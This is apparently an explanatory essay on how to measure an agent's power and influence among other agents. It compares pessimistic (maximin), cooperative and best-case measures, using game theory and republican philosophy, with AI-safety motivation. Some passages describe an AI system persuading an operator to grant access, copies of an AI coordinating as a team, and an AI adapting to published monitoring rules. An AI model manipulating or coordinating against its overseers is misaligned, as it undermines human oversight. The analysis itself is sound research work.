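# Pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about other agents when measuring power and influence

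## Why measuring an agent's power requires an assumption about other agents

In AI safety research, power usually means the ability to achieve many different goals. Researchers want to measure it mostly because they worry about advanced AI systems. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them whatever its designers built it for, and people might lose control over their own affairs in the process. Some researchers would also measure people's power and build AI systems that protect it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, cautiously suggest that increasing a suitable measure of human power might be a safer objective for an AI system than maximising utility directly. Measuring the power of either an AI system or a person requires estimating how much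 it or they could achieve, which depends on what other agents do.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a team project. One member wants the project done well, another wants it done fast, and a third wants it to include a feature she built herself. How well the third member can expect to do, by her own standards, depends on how her teammates behave. If they carry out her orders without fail, she gets the best result that any combination of the team's efforts could produce. If they set out to sabotage her, she gets whatever she can salvage. Most real teammates pursue goals of their own, which overlap partly with hers, so she ends up somewhere in between. She starts with the same skills and equipment in all three cases.

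### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

The idea of power at work here has a history in philosophy, where the "dispositional" view holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned that view into mathematics. Money counts as power on this account because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because restraint gets in the way of most of them. They called their measure POWER, in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word. Stavrianos and Turner give it in a simplified form:

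$$\text{POWER}_D = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a \in A} r(a)\right]$$

Here *A* is the set of actions open to the agent, *r* is a goal written as a score for each action, and *D* is a probability distribution that gives each possible goal a weight. The formula takes the best score the agent can get on each goal, then averages these scores using the weights in *D*. The agent chooses its action after it knows which goal it has, so it may choose a different action for each goal.

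The full version covers an agent that acts over time. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent moves from state to state and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The POWER of an agent in state *s* is

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards if its goal were *R*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. What is left behaves like an average reward per step over the agent's future.

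Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck for good in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can choose between two states and stay in whichever it prefers, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. A third such state would raise its POWER to 3/4. Each additional state raises POWER by less than the one before.

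These values depend on the goals in *D*, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If *D* puts all its weight on the goal of being in a dead-end state, the dead end has the highest POWER. They therefore prove results that hold for most distributions. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids using a distribution. He compares two situations goal by goal, and ranks one above the other only if the agent could do at least as well there on every goal. This leaves many pairs of situations unranked. For example, a person who is rich but housebound and a person who is poor but mobile can't be ranked, because each has an advantage the other lacks. The two approaches disagree about which goals to count, but settling that would not determine what the other agents do, which Oberman's model also has to specify.

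### What an agent can do alone, and what it can do among others

For an agent acting alone, "what it can do" has a definite meaning. The model's fixed probabilities determine how likely each future is under any plan the agent might follow, so each plan gives a probability distribution over futures. The agent can bring about any distribution in the resulting set. Its best possible performance on a goal is the highest score in that set, and calculating it requires no further assumptions.

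When the model includes a second agent, the same plan leads to one future if that agent helps and to another if it gets in the way, so there is no longer a single set of futures to search. For example, Oberman models a person who follows an AI system's advice some fraction of the time and otherwise acts on their own judgement. If that fraction is zero, the futures the person can bring about form a definite set, but if it is above zero, the set is undefined until somebody specifies what messages the AI sends.

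Other agents differ from most things outside an agent's control, such as the weather. A farmer's results depend on the weather, but its probabilities are the same whatever the farmer is trying to do, so this dependence doesn't make the farmer's abilities undefined. Other agents make choices, and they may learn what the measured agent wants and act to promote or prevent it. They may also change course when they see what it is doing. A model can treat them like the weather only after someone has specified how they behave.

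In the discussion under the post, Turner describes getting stuck at this point. In a single-agent model, he writes, "it's pretty clear what an agent can do", but with other reasoners present one has to account for their influence. He and Stavrianos settled on treating the others' behaviour as part of the situation. They hold it fixed, then ask how well the measured agent could do on each goal. A commenter, adamShimi, pointed out that the definition now has an extra input, and that filling it in means finding out what the other players will do, which he called "a whole new complex problem". That seems right. Once the others' behaviour is specified, the calculation is no harder than it was for an agent on its own, but it is hard to justify the behaviour specified.

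### Some terms from game theory

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, a *strategy profile* is a list of how each agent acts. The entries can be conditional ("approve the request if it arrives before noon") or random ("approve half the time"). Fixing the other agents' behaviour means filling in every entry except the measured agent's.

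A *best response* is the action that serves an agent best, given what the others do. The "max" in the formula for POWER selects a best response for each goal. When every agent in a profile is playing a best response to the rest, the profile is a *Nash equilibrium*, and no one could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Stavrianos and Turner use this idea when teammates have their own aims. A situation can have more than one Nash equilibrium. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both Nash equilibria.

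In a *constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. In chess, for example, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1 (with ties given to Black, as in the post), the total is always zero. When such a game has two players, a selfish opponent does you as much damage as a hostile one. In the team project, by contrast, teammates who all want a good product can gain together, so it matters a great deal whether a colleague is selfish or hostile. Stavrianos and Turner prove their main result, on how players' POWER adds up, for constant-sum games.

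### An AI system and its operator

A small example shows how far the choice of assumption can move the result. All its figures are invented. An AI system has one of two goals, with equal weight on each. It can work alone, using the tools it already has, or it can request access to further systems from a human operator, who approves or refuses. A refusal leaves it worse off than if it had never asked, perhaps because the wait has used up time. The chances of success are these:

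| What happens | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI works alone | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The AI requests access and the operator approves | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The AI requests access and the operator refuses | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the operator always refuses. On goal 1, the AI gets 0.3 if it works alone and 0.1 after a refusal, so it works alone. On goal 2, it gets 0.5 alone and 0.2 after a refusal, so it works alone again. Its average power is (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4.

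If the operator always approves, asking is better on both goals, and average power is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8.

Finally, suppose the operator approves requests with probability 0.5. If the AI makes a request, it achieves goal 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is higher than the 0.3 it gets alone, so it asks. For goal 2, the probability with a request is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is lower than the 0.5 it gets alone, so it doesn't ask. Its average power is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5.

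The AI averages less than 0.6 here, the midpoint between 0.4 and 0.8, because it has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer. If it knew each decision in advance, it would ask only when the operator was going to approve, and would average exactly 0.6. So the assumption about the operator has to cover both the operator's behaviour and what the AI knows about it. The three results above assume that the AI knows only how often the operator approves.

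The AI's abilities, the table, the goals and their weights are the same in every calculation. Two analysts could agree on every fact about this system and still report its power as 0.4 and 0.8, because they expect different things of the person receiving the request. If the company's rule were to restrict any system that scored above 0.6, the analysts would disagree about whether to restrict this one.

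### Power and influence

An agent's influence is its effect on what others do or on how things turn out for them. Unlike power, it doesn't involve the agent's own goals. In an early example of confusion between the two, another commenter on the post, Ericf, objected that "power" in sociology means something like how much a person can change their surroundings, for whatever reason, whereas POWER measures results. Turner replied that POWER measures an expected ability to bring about results, and that many philosophers use the word that way. A companion post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, offers a separate measure of a player's effect on any quantifiable outcome.

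Oberman needs both ideas, and calls both of them power. The power of a person taking advice is what they can still secure for themselves. The power of the AI giving the advice is how far it could move the person's actions, and the states that follow, away from what would have happened without it. This second quantity is influence in the sense used here, and it fully includes the capacity to destroy. Oberman describes someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route unaided. The driver still wants to reach the same places, but more of the driver's behaviour now depends on the assistant.

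An agent can have a lot of influence and little power. Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that when developers train a group of AI agents only to do well at a shared task, the group can come to depend so heavily on one member that its failure would ruin everyone's results. They call this a concentration of power. But the harm an agent does to the others by breaking down doesn't show that it could have got what it wanted. An agent can also have power without influence. When the AI in the operator example works alone and succeeds, it has not affected the operator's decisions.

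Power and influence overlap when an agent can change how others treat it. If the AI could write requests so persuasive that an operator who always refused came to approve every one, it would have influence over the operator, and its power would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. A measure captures this only if the analyst assumes that the operator refuses plain requests and approves persuasive ones, rather than that the operator refuses everything. Turner acknowledges a similar gap in his work with Stavrianos. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who convinces the other that he will tear off his own steering wheel gains a kind of power over him, which Turner says the work does not try to cover.

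### What "pessimistic" and "optimistic" mean

A *pessimistic* assumption is that other agents act against the measured agent, meaning the person or AI system whose power the analyst is calculating. An *optimistic* assumption is that they help it. Both words describe the measured agent's prospects, not humanity's. They are easy to confuse with their everyday meanings, because someone who is pessimistic about AI usually fears that AI systems will be strong, whereas a pessimistic assumption makes an AI system look weak.

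In the operator example, the pessimistic figure is 0.4 and the optimistic figure is 0.8. Someone worried about the AI would find 0.4 the more reassuring number. If the roles are swapped and the table stays the same, a person can work alone or ask an AI system for help, and the AI helps or refuses. The pessimistic figure for the person is still 0.4, but it is now the more troubling number because it is all the person can count on if the AI works against them. Assuming that others resist therefore makes the danger look smaller when measuring the AI's power and larger when measuring the person's.

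An analyst who wanted to err on the side of caution might therefore make optimistic assumptions about other agents when measuring AI systems and pessimistic ones when measuring people. But an operator who approves everything may be as unrealistic as one who approves nothing, and an analyst who always assumes the former will raise alarms about systems that no one would have helped.

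## The worst-case view: power is what an agent can guarantee

The worst-case view measures what an agent could secure whatever the others did. An analyst can take this view without believing that the others are hostile. Suppose two tenants have lived in the same building for thirty years, one with a lease that no landlord can cancel, and the other with no lease but a landlord who likes her and lets her stay. On the worst-case view, only the tenant with the lease has the power to stay. The other may well live there until she dies, but she would have to leave if the landlord changed his mind or sold the building to someone who didn't want her there.

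An analyst can also calculate a worst-case figure without working out what the other agents want or how likely each of their actions is, though she does have to list the actions available to them. As adamShimi noted, this avoids the difficulty he saw in Stavrianos and Turner's definition. An agent that plays its safest strategy will do at least as well as the figure on average, whoever the other agents are. This is valuable when their motives are hard to read, as an advanced AI system's may be. But the guarantee holds only if the list is complete. If the analyst overlooks an action, the guarantee fails against any opponent who thinks of it, and a very capable opponent is more likely to do so.

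### The maximin value

Game theorists call the amount an agent can guarantee its *maximin value*. For a goal *r* it is

$$\max_{a \in A}\;\min_{b \in B}\; r(a,b)$$

where *B* contains everything the other agents could do between them, and $r(a,b)$ is the measured agent's score when it does *a* and they do *b*. For each of its own actions, the agent finds the lowest score the others could leave it with. It then takes the action for which that lowest score is highest. Worst-case power is the average of these values over the agent's possible goals:

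$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a \in A}\;\min_{b \in B}\; r(a,b)\right]$$

In the operator example this comes to 0.4, because for both goals the worst response to a request is a refusal. Oberman's guaranteed human power applies the same idea to a person who takes advice from an AI system.

The maximin value also sets a minimum in bargaining, because a player offered less would do better to refuse. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) calls an outcome individually rational if each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves without help from others.

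### The order in which agents choose

In the maximin formula the measured agent chooses first. It settles on *a*, and the others then pick whatever *b* hurts it most. Swapping the two operations gives a different quantity:

$$\min_{b \in B}\;\max_{a \in A}\; r(a,b)$$

Now the others commit first and the agent picks its best reply. The resulting value is never lower than the maximin value, because the agent can always ignore what it knows about the others' choices and play its maximin strategy.

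Aumann drew the distinction for coalitions, groups of players who act together. A coalition is *alpha-effective* for a result if it has a single strategy that secures at least that result whatever the other players do. It is *beta-effective* for the result if, for each thing the other players could do, it has a strategy, possibly a different one each time, that secures at least that result.

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which alpha- and beta-effectiveness differ. Ann and Ben each lay down a coin without seeing the other's. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Ann can beat either of Ben's choices by laying the same side, and Ben can beat either of hers by laying the opposite side. Both are therefore beta-effective for winning, so the beta definition gives both of them the power to win, even though only one of them can. Neither has that power on the alpha definition,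 because neither can guarantee a win. Ann loses with either choice if Ben lays the opposite side, and Ben loses with either choice if Ann lays the same side.

This result depends on Ann and Ben having to pick a side of the coin. If they may toss their coins instead, each can guarantee a 0.5 chance of winning, and neither can guarantee more, whoever chooses first. Aumann notes that, by a theorem of John von Neumann's, the two kinds of effectiveness coincide in every finite two-player game once players can randomise. But randomising protects a player only if the opponent can't predict how the coin will land. If Ben could predict Ann's tosses, she could no longer guarantee any chance of winning.

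With more than two players the gap can survive randomising. In an example of Aumann's, two partners choose a row together and an outsider chooses a column. Each cell gives the first partner's payoff and then the second's:

| | Outsider picks left | Outsider picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Partners pick top | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Partners pick bottom | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The two partners want to get at least 0 each. If the outsider picks left, they can pick bottom, and if the outsider picks right, they can pick top. If the outsider picks left with probability *q*, the partners can pick top with probability 1 − *q*, and each then averages exactly 0. They are beta-effective because they can respond this way to any strategy the outsider chooses. But no single strategy chosen in advance guarantees both partners at least 0. Any chance of picking top leaves the second partner below 0 on average if the outsider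 picks left, and any chance of picking bottom does the same to the first partner if the outsider picks right.

Aumann found alpha-effectiveness more intuitive at first sight but suspected that beta-effectiveness might prove more important. He showed that when players repeat a game forever, beta-effectiveness picks out exactly the payoffs that no coalition would break away from.

Whether the alpha or beta version better measures power seems to depend on who can observe whom. Suppose a company publishes the rules that its monitoring software follows and rarely changes them. An AI system under that monitoring can choose its behaviour after the company has committed to its rules, so the beta version describes the system's abilities better. If the company's staff can watch what the system does and adjust, the alpha version is closer. When players take turns and see every move, as in chess, the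 rules already settle the order of choice. For any set of outcomes in such a game, either one player can force the result into the set or the other can keep it out (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, *A new game equivalence, its logic and algebra*). Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) have built a logic in which the analyst states the order of choice explicitly.

### What "can" means in Coalition Logic

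Coalition Logic is a formal language for reasoning about what groups of agents are able to do. Its formula [*C*]φ means that the coalition *C* can force φ to be true. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, used alpha-effectiveness to give this "can" its meaning, and Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, gave the condition in full:

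$$X \in E(C) \iff \exists \sigma_C\; \forall \sigma_{\overline{C}}\;\; o(\sigma_C, \sigma_{\overline{C}}) \in X$$

*E* is an *effectivity function*, which lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition can force. Under the condition, a set *X* is on the list for *C* if *C* has a joint strategy $\sigma_C$ such that, for every joint strategy $\sigma_{\overline{C}}$ of the agents outside *C*, the outcome *o* falls in *X*. *Beyond Ability* (2026) still defines ability this way. Pauly points out that his framework would also work with beta-effectiveness. The alpha version has the advantage that two opposed groups can never both have the power to force contradictory outcomes, whereas Ann and Ben would both have that power under the beta version.

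Pauly's example of a legislature shows how much an analyst can learn from this definition without knowing how anyone will vote. Six members are considering a law that has two possible versions. A committee of members 2, 3 and 4 decides by majority which version to propose. All six then vote, with member 1, the chair, breaking ties. If the proposal fails, it goes back to the committee, possibly for ever. Four coalitions of equal size have very different powers:

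| Coalition | What it can force, however the others vote |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Either version of the law, or endless deadlock |
| 1, 4 and 5 | Some law or endless deadlock, but not a particular version |
| 2, 3 and 4 | That any law that passes is the version it prefers, but not that one passes |
| 4, 5 and 6 | None of these results |

The definition gives an odder result when agents want the same thing. In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini describe a game in which two people each choose between two events, such as a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. The most that either can do alone is rule out a shared evening at one concert by going to the other. Neither can guarantee that they spend the evening together, even if both would happily go to either concert as long as they had company. They have that power only when the analyst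 counts them as a coalition.

### Whether the opponent knows the goal

A worst-case calculation also requires an assumption about what the opponent knows. Suppose an agent has one of two goals, to go through the left door or to go through the right door, and the calculation weights them equally. The agent scores 1 if it gets through the door it wants and 0 otherwise. An opponent can lock one of the doors.

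A *goal-aware opponent* knows which door the agent wants and locks it, so the agent scores 0 on both goals and its power is 0. If the opponent doesn't know the goal and locks the left-hand door, the agent fails on one goal and succeeds on the other, so its power is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. Choosing a door at random doesn't help this opponent. If it locks the left-hand door with probability *q*, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − *q* on the left-hand goal and *q* on the right-hand goal, and these average 0.5 whatever *q* is.

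The formula for worst-case power given earlier assumes a goal-aware opponent, because it takes the minimum separately for each goal before averaging. To model an opponent who doesn't know the goal, the analyst averages first:

$$\min_{b \in B}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a \in A} r(a,b)\right]$$

This figure is always at least as high as the other. (The formula also lets the agent see what the opponent has done before acting, but this makes no difference in the door example.) In the operator example the two figures are equal, because refusing is the worst thing the operator can do to the AI, whichever goal the AI has.

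Turner's first idea for measuring power among several agents was goal-aware. In the discussion under the post, he recalls a formula that amounted to everyone else "minmax-ing you on any goal you chose", and says that it "wasn't quite right", but doesn't explain why there. The doors example shows one possible difficulty. The figure of 0 is an average over two different situations, one with the left-hand door locked and one with the right-hand door locked, whereas POWER for an agent on its own is an average over goals in a single situation. The definition that Turner and Stavrianos adopted instead fixes the others' behaviour, so the situation is the same for every goal. With the left-hand door locked, for instance, it gives 0.5.

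An opponent is likely to know more about a person's goals than about an AI system's. An AI assistant that has read someone's messages for a year probably has a good idea of what she wants, but an AI system's overseers may have little idea of what it wants, if it wants anything. Assuming a goal-aware opponent is therefore more reasonable when the analyst is measuring people's power. When the analyst is measuring an AI system's power, this assumption makes the system look weaker than it is, because it includes well-aimed resistance that the overseers may be unable to offer.

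### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a view of freedom that resembles worst-case power. It belongs to republicanism, a political tradition that goes back to Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes the Roman view that a free person could choose as they wished within a standard range of choices, regardless of what others wanted them to do. On this view, a slave was unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed.

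Pettit calls this freedom *non-domination* and contrasts it with merely being left alone. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017), a critical study of the view, discusses Pettit's image of a doorkeeper who has left every door open but could shut any of them at will. People can walk through the doors, but they are not free in Pettit's sense, however unlikely the doorkeeper is to shut one. This is true even if he is kind or has moral objections to shutting doors, because he could stop being kind or change his morals.

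*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it. The word "uncontrolled" allows for interference that people have arranged for themselves. In Simpson's example, a drinker gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until a day after he asks. When she keeps the promise, she restricts his choice on his own terms, so she doesn't dominate him. She would dominate him if she held on to the key to annoy him, or for his own good.

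Non-domination concerns whether anyone could interfere with a person, not how much that person would have left if they did, so it isn't quite a maximin value. It also allows for probability. Lovett and Pettit grant that total protection is impossible. They want institutions to make non-interference as likely as possible in every scenario, including those in which a powerful person wishes to interfere, however improbable that wish may be. In game terms, they assume the worst about what others want but use ordinary probabilities for what happens next. They propose an "eyeball test" as a rough standard of enough protection: people should be able to look others in the eye without fear or deference arising from the others' power to interfere.

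### The problem of possible coalitions

A lease protects a tenant only because courts and police would enforce it. If they sided with the landlord, she would be evicted as quickly as her neighbour. In the maximin formula, *B* contains everything that all the other agents could do together, and they could reduce almost anyone's score on almost any goal to nearly nothing.

Simpson turns this into an objection to Pettit. In Simpson's example, a slave has three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him, though none could alone. If one master is ready to attack and the other two are benevolent, the slave depends on the goodwill of each benevolent master, because either could join in. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated if all three are benevolent. Two masters would now have to change their minds instead of one, but nothing outside their own wills prevents it, and the slave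 would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. The same holds for anyone who lives among other people, including kings, presidents and generals, so if a possible coalition is enough for domination, nobody is free. Dowding raised an earlier version of this difficulty in a paper on the "coalition problem".

A republican might answer that uncoordinated masters don't dominate, because only an individual or an organised group can. Simpson thinks Pettit can't say this. In Pettit's theory, the state protects citizens from one another, and the citizens' readiness to resist protects them from the state. But no citizen can resist a state alone, and citizens as a whole are not an organised group with a will of its own. If Pettit counts their ability to rise up together as a power, he must also count the ability of three kindly masters to turn on their slave.

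Lovett and Pettit reply that a collection of people has a joint power only if it is a "capable team". If its members came to share a wish to interfere, they would all know that they shared it and would all know a way to act on it. Lovett and Pettit describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully. But even if two of them wanted to, they wouldn't dominate her, because neither would know about the other, and sounding people out would be risky in a society where most would be appalled. A Black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century might well face a capable team, because everyone there would know that if one person told him to leave, the rest would back it up. Citizens of a healthy democracy can likewise be a capable team against an abusive government, because each protester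 can expect others' support, but they needn't be one against a random individual.

Logicians face a similar choice about what counts as an ability. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* uses variations on a problem in which two generals, camped on separate hills, must coordinate an attack on an enemy fortress. They may be able to take the fortress in the sense that they have enough soldiers, but lack the ability in another sense if neither knows what the other will do.

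The reply seems right about the jogger, but it gives up part of the worst-case view's appeal, because an analyst now has to find out who knows what about whom, and that can change quickly. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave of uncoordinated masters may have good reason to fear them, because the masters could so easily become a capable team. They attribute his fear to the probability of future domination, which an analyst would have to forecast. AI systems might also become a capable team much more easily than people do. Copies of one system that share a message channel could perhaps learn each other's intentions and agree on a plan at very little risk. Simpson responds in *Freedom and Trust* (2019), and Pettit notes that Niko Kolodny has since challenged the role republicans give to non-domination.

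### Counting only plausible opposition

Another way to keep the worst case from becoming absurd is to exclude actions that nobody would have reason to take. Bulling, Jamroga and Dix do this in *Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play*, which extends alternating-time temporal logic, a relative of Coalition Logic that covers what coalitions can force over a series of moves. The analyst specifies a set of plausible strategy profiles, then works out what agents could bring about if only those were allowed. The set might contain only Nash equilibria, or only profiles in which no one plays a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse for the player than some other strategy, whatever the others do.

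The restriction matters in cases like driving. On a two-lane road, any oncoming driver could swerve across the line, so under the unrestricted definition no motorist has the power to get home. But swerving is a dominated strategy for a driver who wants to live. Once the analyst rules it out, a careful motorist can guarantee getting home, as far as other drivers are concerned.

If the analyst restricts only the opponents, the guaranteed value becomes

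$$\max_{a \in A}\;\min_{b \in P}\; r(a,b)$$

where *P* is the plausible part of *B*. When *P* is the whole of *B*, this is the ordinary maximin value. Taking strategies out of *P* can raise the result but never lower it. When only one strategy is left, the agent is simply making its best response to known behaviour, as in Stavrianos and Turner's definition. There is a whole range of measures in between, and an analyst can report how the figure changes as *P* shrinks.

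Someone measuring power has to know something about what the other agents want before she can rule out even their dominated strategies. This is easy with drivers, since nearly all of them want to survive the trip. But if nobody has established an AI system's goals, she can't tell which actions it has reason to avoid, so she has to include all of them when measuring what people could guarantee for themselves against it.

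## The cooperative view: power is what an agent could do with others' help

On the cooperative view, an agent's power includes whatever it could achieve if other people helped. For example, a government minister who signs an order to close a coal mine relies on civil servants to draft the notices, inspectors to deliver them, and the mine's managers to send the workers home. Most of us would say he has a lot of power over the mine, because these people will probably comply. On the worst-case view he has almost none, because any of them could refuse.

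### Best-case power

*Best-case power* takes this idea as far as it will go. For each goal, it uses the highest score that any combination of everyone's actions could produce, and then it averages these scores:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\max_{a \in A}\;\max_{b \in B}\; r(a,b)\right]$$

As before, *B* contains everything the other agents could jointly do. In the operator example, the AI's best-case power is 0.8, its average when the operator always approves. The order in which agents choose affects the worst case but not the best case, because the agent and its helpers are all looking for the same combination.

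The helpers need to know what to aim for. Suppose both doors from the earlier example are locked, and a helper has time to unlock only one. If the helper knows which door the agent wants, the agent always gets through and its power is 1. A helper who doesn't know, and can't be told, will unlock the wrong door for one of the two goals, so the agent's power is 0.5. Usually the agent can say which door it wants. An AI system might hide a goal that people would object to, but it could still ask for the left-hand door without explaining why.

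### How power works through other people

The best argument for the cooperative view is that most of the power people care about works like the minister's. A chief executive can't make her company's products, drive its lorries or lend it money all by herself. An analyst who ignores what employees, suppliers and banks do at the chief executive's request will measure only what she could do alone.

Powerful people may not have to ask for help. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen work out what he would want and do it without being told. Other mafiosi, who have to plead with and bribe people to get anything done, envy him. Abizadeh also describes a capitalist who would move his large corporation abroad if taxes rose. The government knows this about large corporations, so it keeps taxes low, and he never has to make a threat.

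Best-case power is also useful to someone worried about an AI system because it is an upper bound. Nothing the operator does can raise the AI's average above 0.8. If a company restricted only systems that scored above 0.9, it could clear this one without studying the operator. Like a worst-case guarantee, the bound is reliable only if the list of actions is complete. If the analyst forgot that the operator could also hand over a password, the true maximum might be higher.

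### Power despite resistance and power with assistance

Social theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent's power includes what it can do with others' help. Max Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance, and many later writers followed him. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) thinks this covers only part of the subject. He draws on Hannah Arendt, who emphasised what people can do together, and defines an agent's social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty. Social power in this sense is close to best-case power if all the other agents assist, and to worst-case power if they all resist.

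Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that Abizadeh's definition makes all of an agent's power social. If both groups are empty, the definition would seem to cover a castaway moving a rock. Kolodny would drop resistance from the definition and treat social power as a capacity to bring something about with the assistance of some people, thereby affecting others.

Brian Barry was more reluctant to count unprompted help as power. *Power and Luck* (2012) recounts that he took power to be an ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires, and called it luck when they would have gone that way regardless. Keith Dowding likewise says that people who benefit passively from the way society is organised have "systematic luck", not power. The tenant whose landlord is fond of her looks lucky in this sense. Abizadeh says the godfather is not merely lucky, because his henchmen would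 have acted differently if he had wanted something different.

Averaging over many goals captures much of this difference. The landlord's fondness for the tenant helps her stay in her home but may not help with her other goals, whereas the henchmen would help the godfather with nearly anything. So the godfather scores high and the tenant scores low, without anyone having to decide what counts as luck.

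POWER counts some things that Barry would leave out. In an example that goes back to Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), Abizadeh discusses a farmer who owns a rainmaking machine and leaves it off because it is already raining. He argues that she has the power to ensure rain that day, even though she doesn't cause it. The rain wouldn't lower her POWER either, because the measure doesn't subtract what would have happened anyway.

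### Whether one agent's power must come at another's expense

Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, thinks the idea that nobody can gain power unless somebody else loses it fits some situations but can't explain the mixture of conflict and cooperation in, for example, democratic politics. The idea can seem to follow if power means overcoming resistance. Read finds it in ancient Java and China, and in modern scholars of international relations such as Robert Gilpin, who wrote that one state's gain of power is "by necessity another's loss".

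Read also points out that common definitions of power don't require it to be zero-sum. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1640 that a man's power is only the amount by which it exceeds someone else's, but in *Leviathan*, eleven years later, he defined it as a man's present means of obtaining some future good, which leaves open whether anyone else loses. He still expected people to lose in practice when goods were scarce and no law made trust safe. Robert Dahl's definition, that A has power over B if A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, doesn't require B to end up worse off. Read argues that Dahl's definition became zero-sum only when researchers applied it.

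Best-case power need not be zero-sum, since a better tool can raise what every member of a team could achieve. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals their total best-case power. This equality seems to need a further condition. Suppose two colleagues each score 2 if both switch to new software, 1 if both keep the old and 0 if they use different versions. If both keep the old software, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1 although the best case is 2. The equality holds here only if they settle on the better equilibrium, in which both switch.

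Even when everyone's best-case power rises together, they may not all be able to use it at once.

### Three firms in one market

Suppose three identical firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to make, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus the firms' total output (or 0 if the total exceeds 1). Profit is the only goal here, so there is no need to average over goals.

If the other two firms make *X* between them, a firm that makes *q* earns *q*(1 − *X* − *q*). As long as *X* is below 1, its best choice is *q* = (1 − *X*)/2. When all three firms follow this rule, each makes 1/4, the price is 1/4, and each earns 1/16. If two of them merge, the two remaining sellers each make 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9. The merger helps the firm outside it because the merged pair makes less than the two did separately, which raises the price.

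| What the other two firms do | Profit of the measured firm | Combined profit of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Flood the market | 0 | 0 |
| Compete separately | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Merge and compete as one firm | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Shut down | 1/4 | 0 |

The firm's worst-case power is 0 and its best-case power is 1/4. Both figures require the other two firms to give up all of their profit, out of spite in the worst case and out of generosity in the best case. The figure of 1/9 is also optimistic, but less so, because the other firms still pursue their own profit after they merge.

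Now suppose all three consider merging. Together they would produce 1/2, sell it at a price of 1/2 and earn 1/4, or 1/12 each if they share equally. But each firm may reason that it could earn 1/9 by staying out while the other two merged, and so demand at least 1/9 to join. Their demands would total at least 1/3, more than the 1/4 available. Each firm is right about what it would earn as the only one to stay out, but only one firm can be in that position.

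A high best-case figure is therefore a poor basis for a claim, although it can still serve as a ceiling. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, use optimistic values as the most that any group should receive. One of their applications is a queue for a machine that handles one job at a time. Suppose three people each lose 1 for every period until their job is done, so they lose 6 in total, and they can pay one another to share the loss differently. The best case for one person is to go first and lose 1, and the worst is to go last and lose 3. The best case for any pair is to take the first two places and lose 1 + 2 = 3. If no pair may do better than that, every pair bears at least 3 of the 6, so the remaining person bears at most 3 and does no worse than their worst case. Atay and Trudeau prove that ceilings give this guarantee whenever one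 person's actions can only narrow others' options, as taking a place in the queue does, but the guarantee can fail when people's actions widen one another's options.

### What to expect of outsiders

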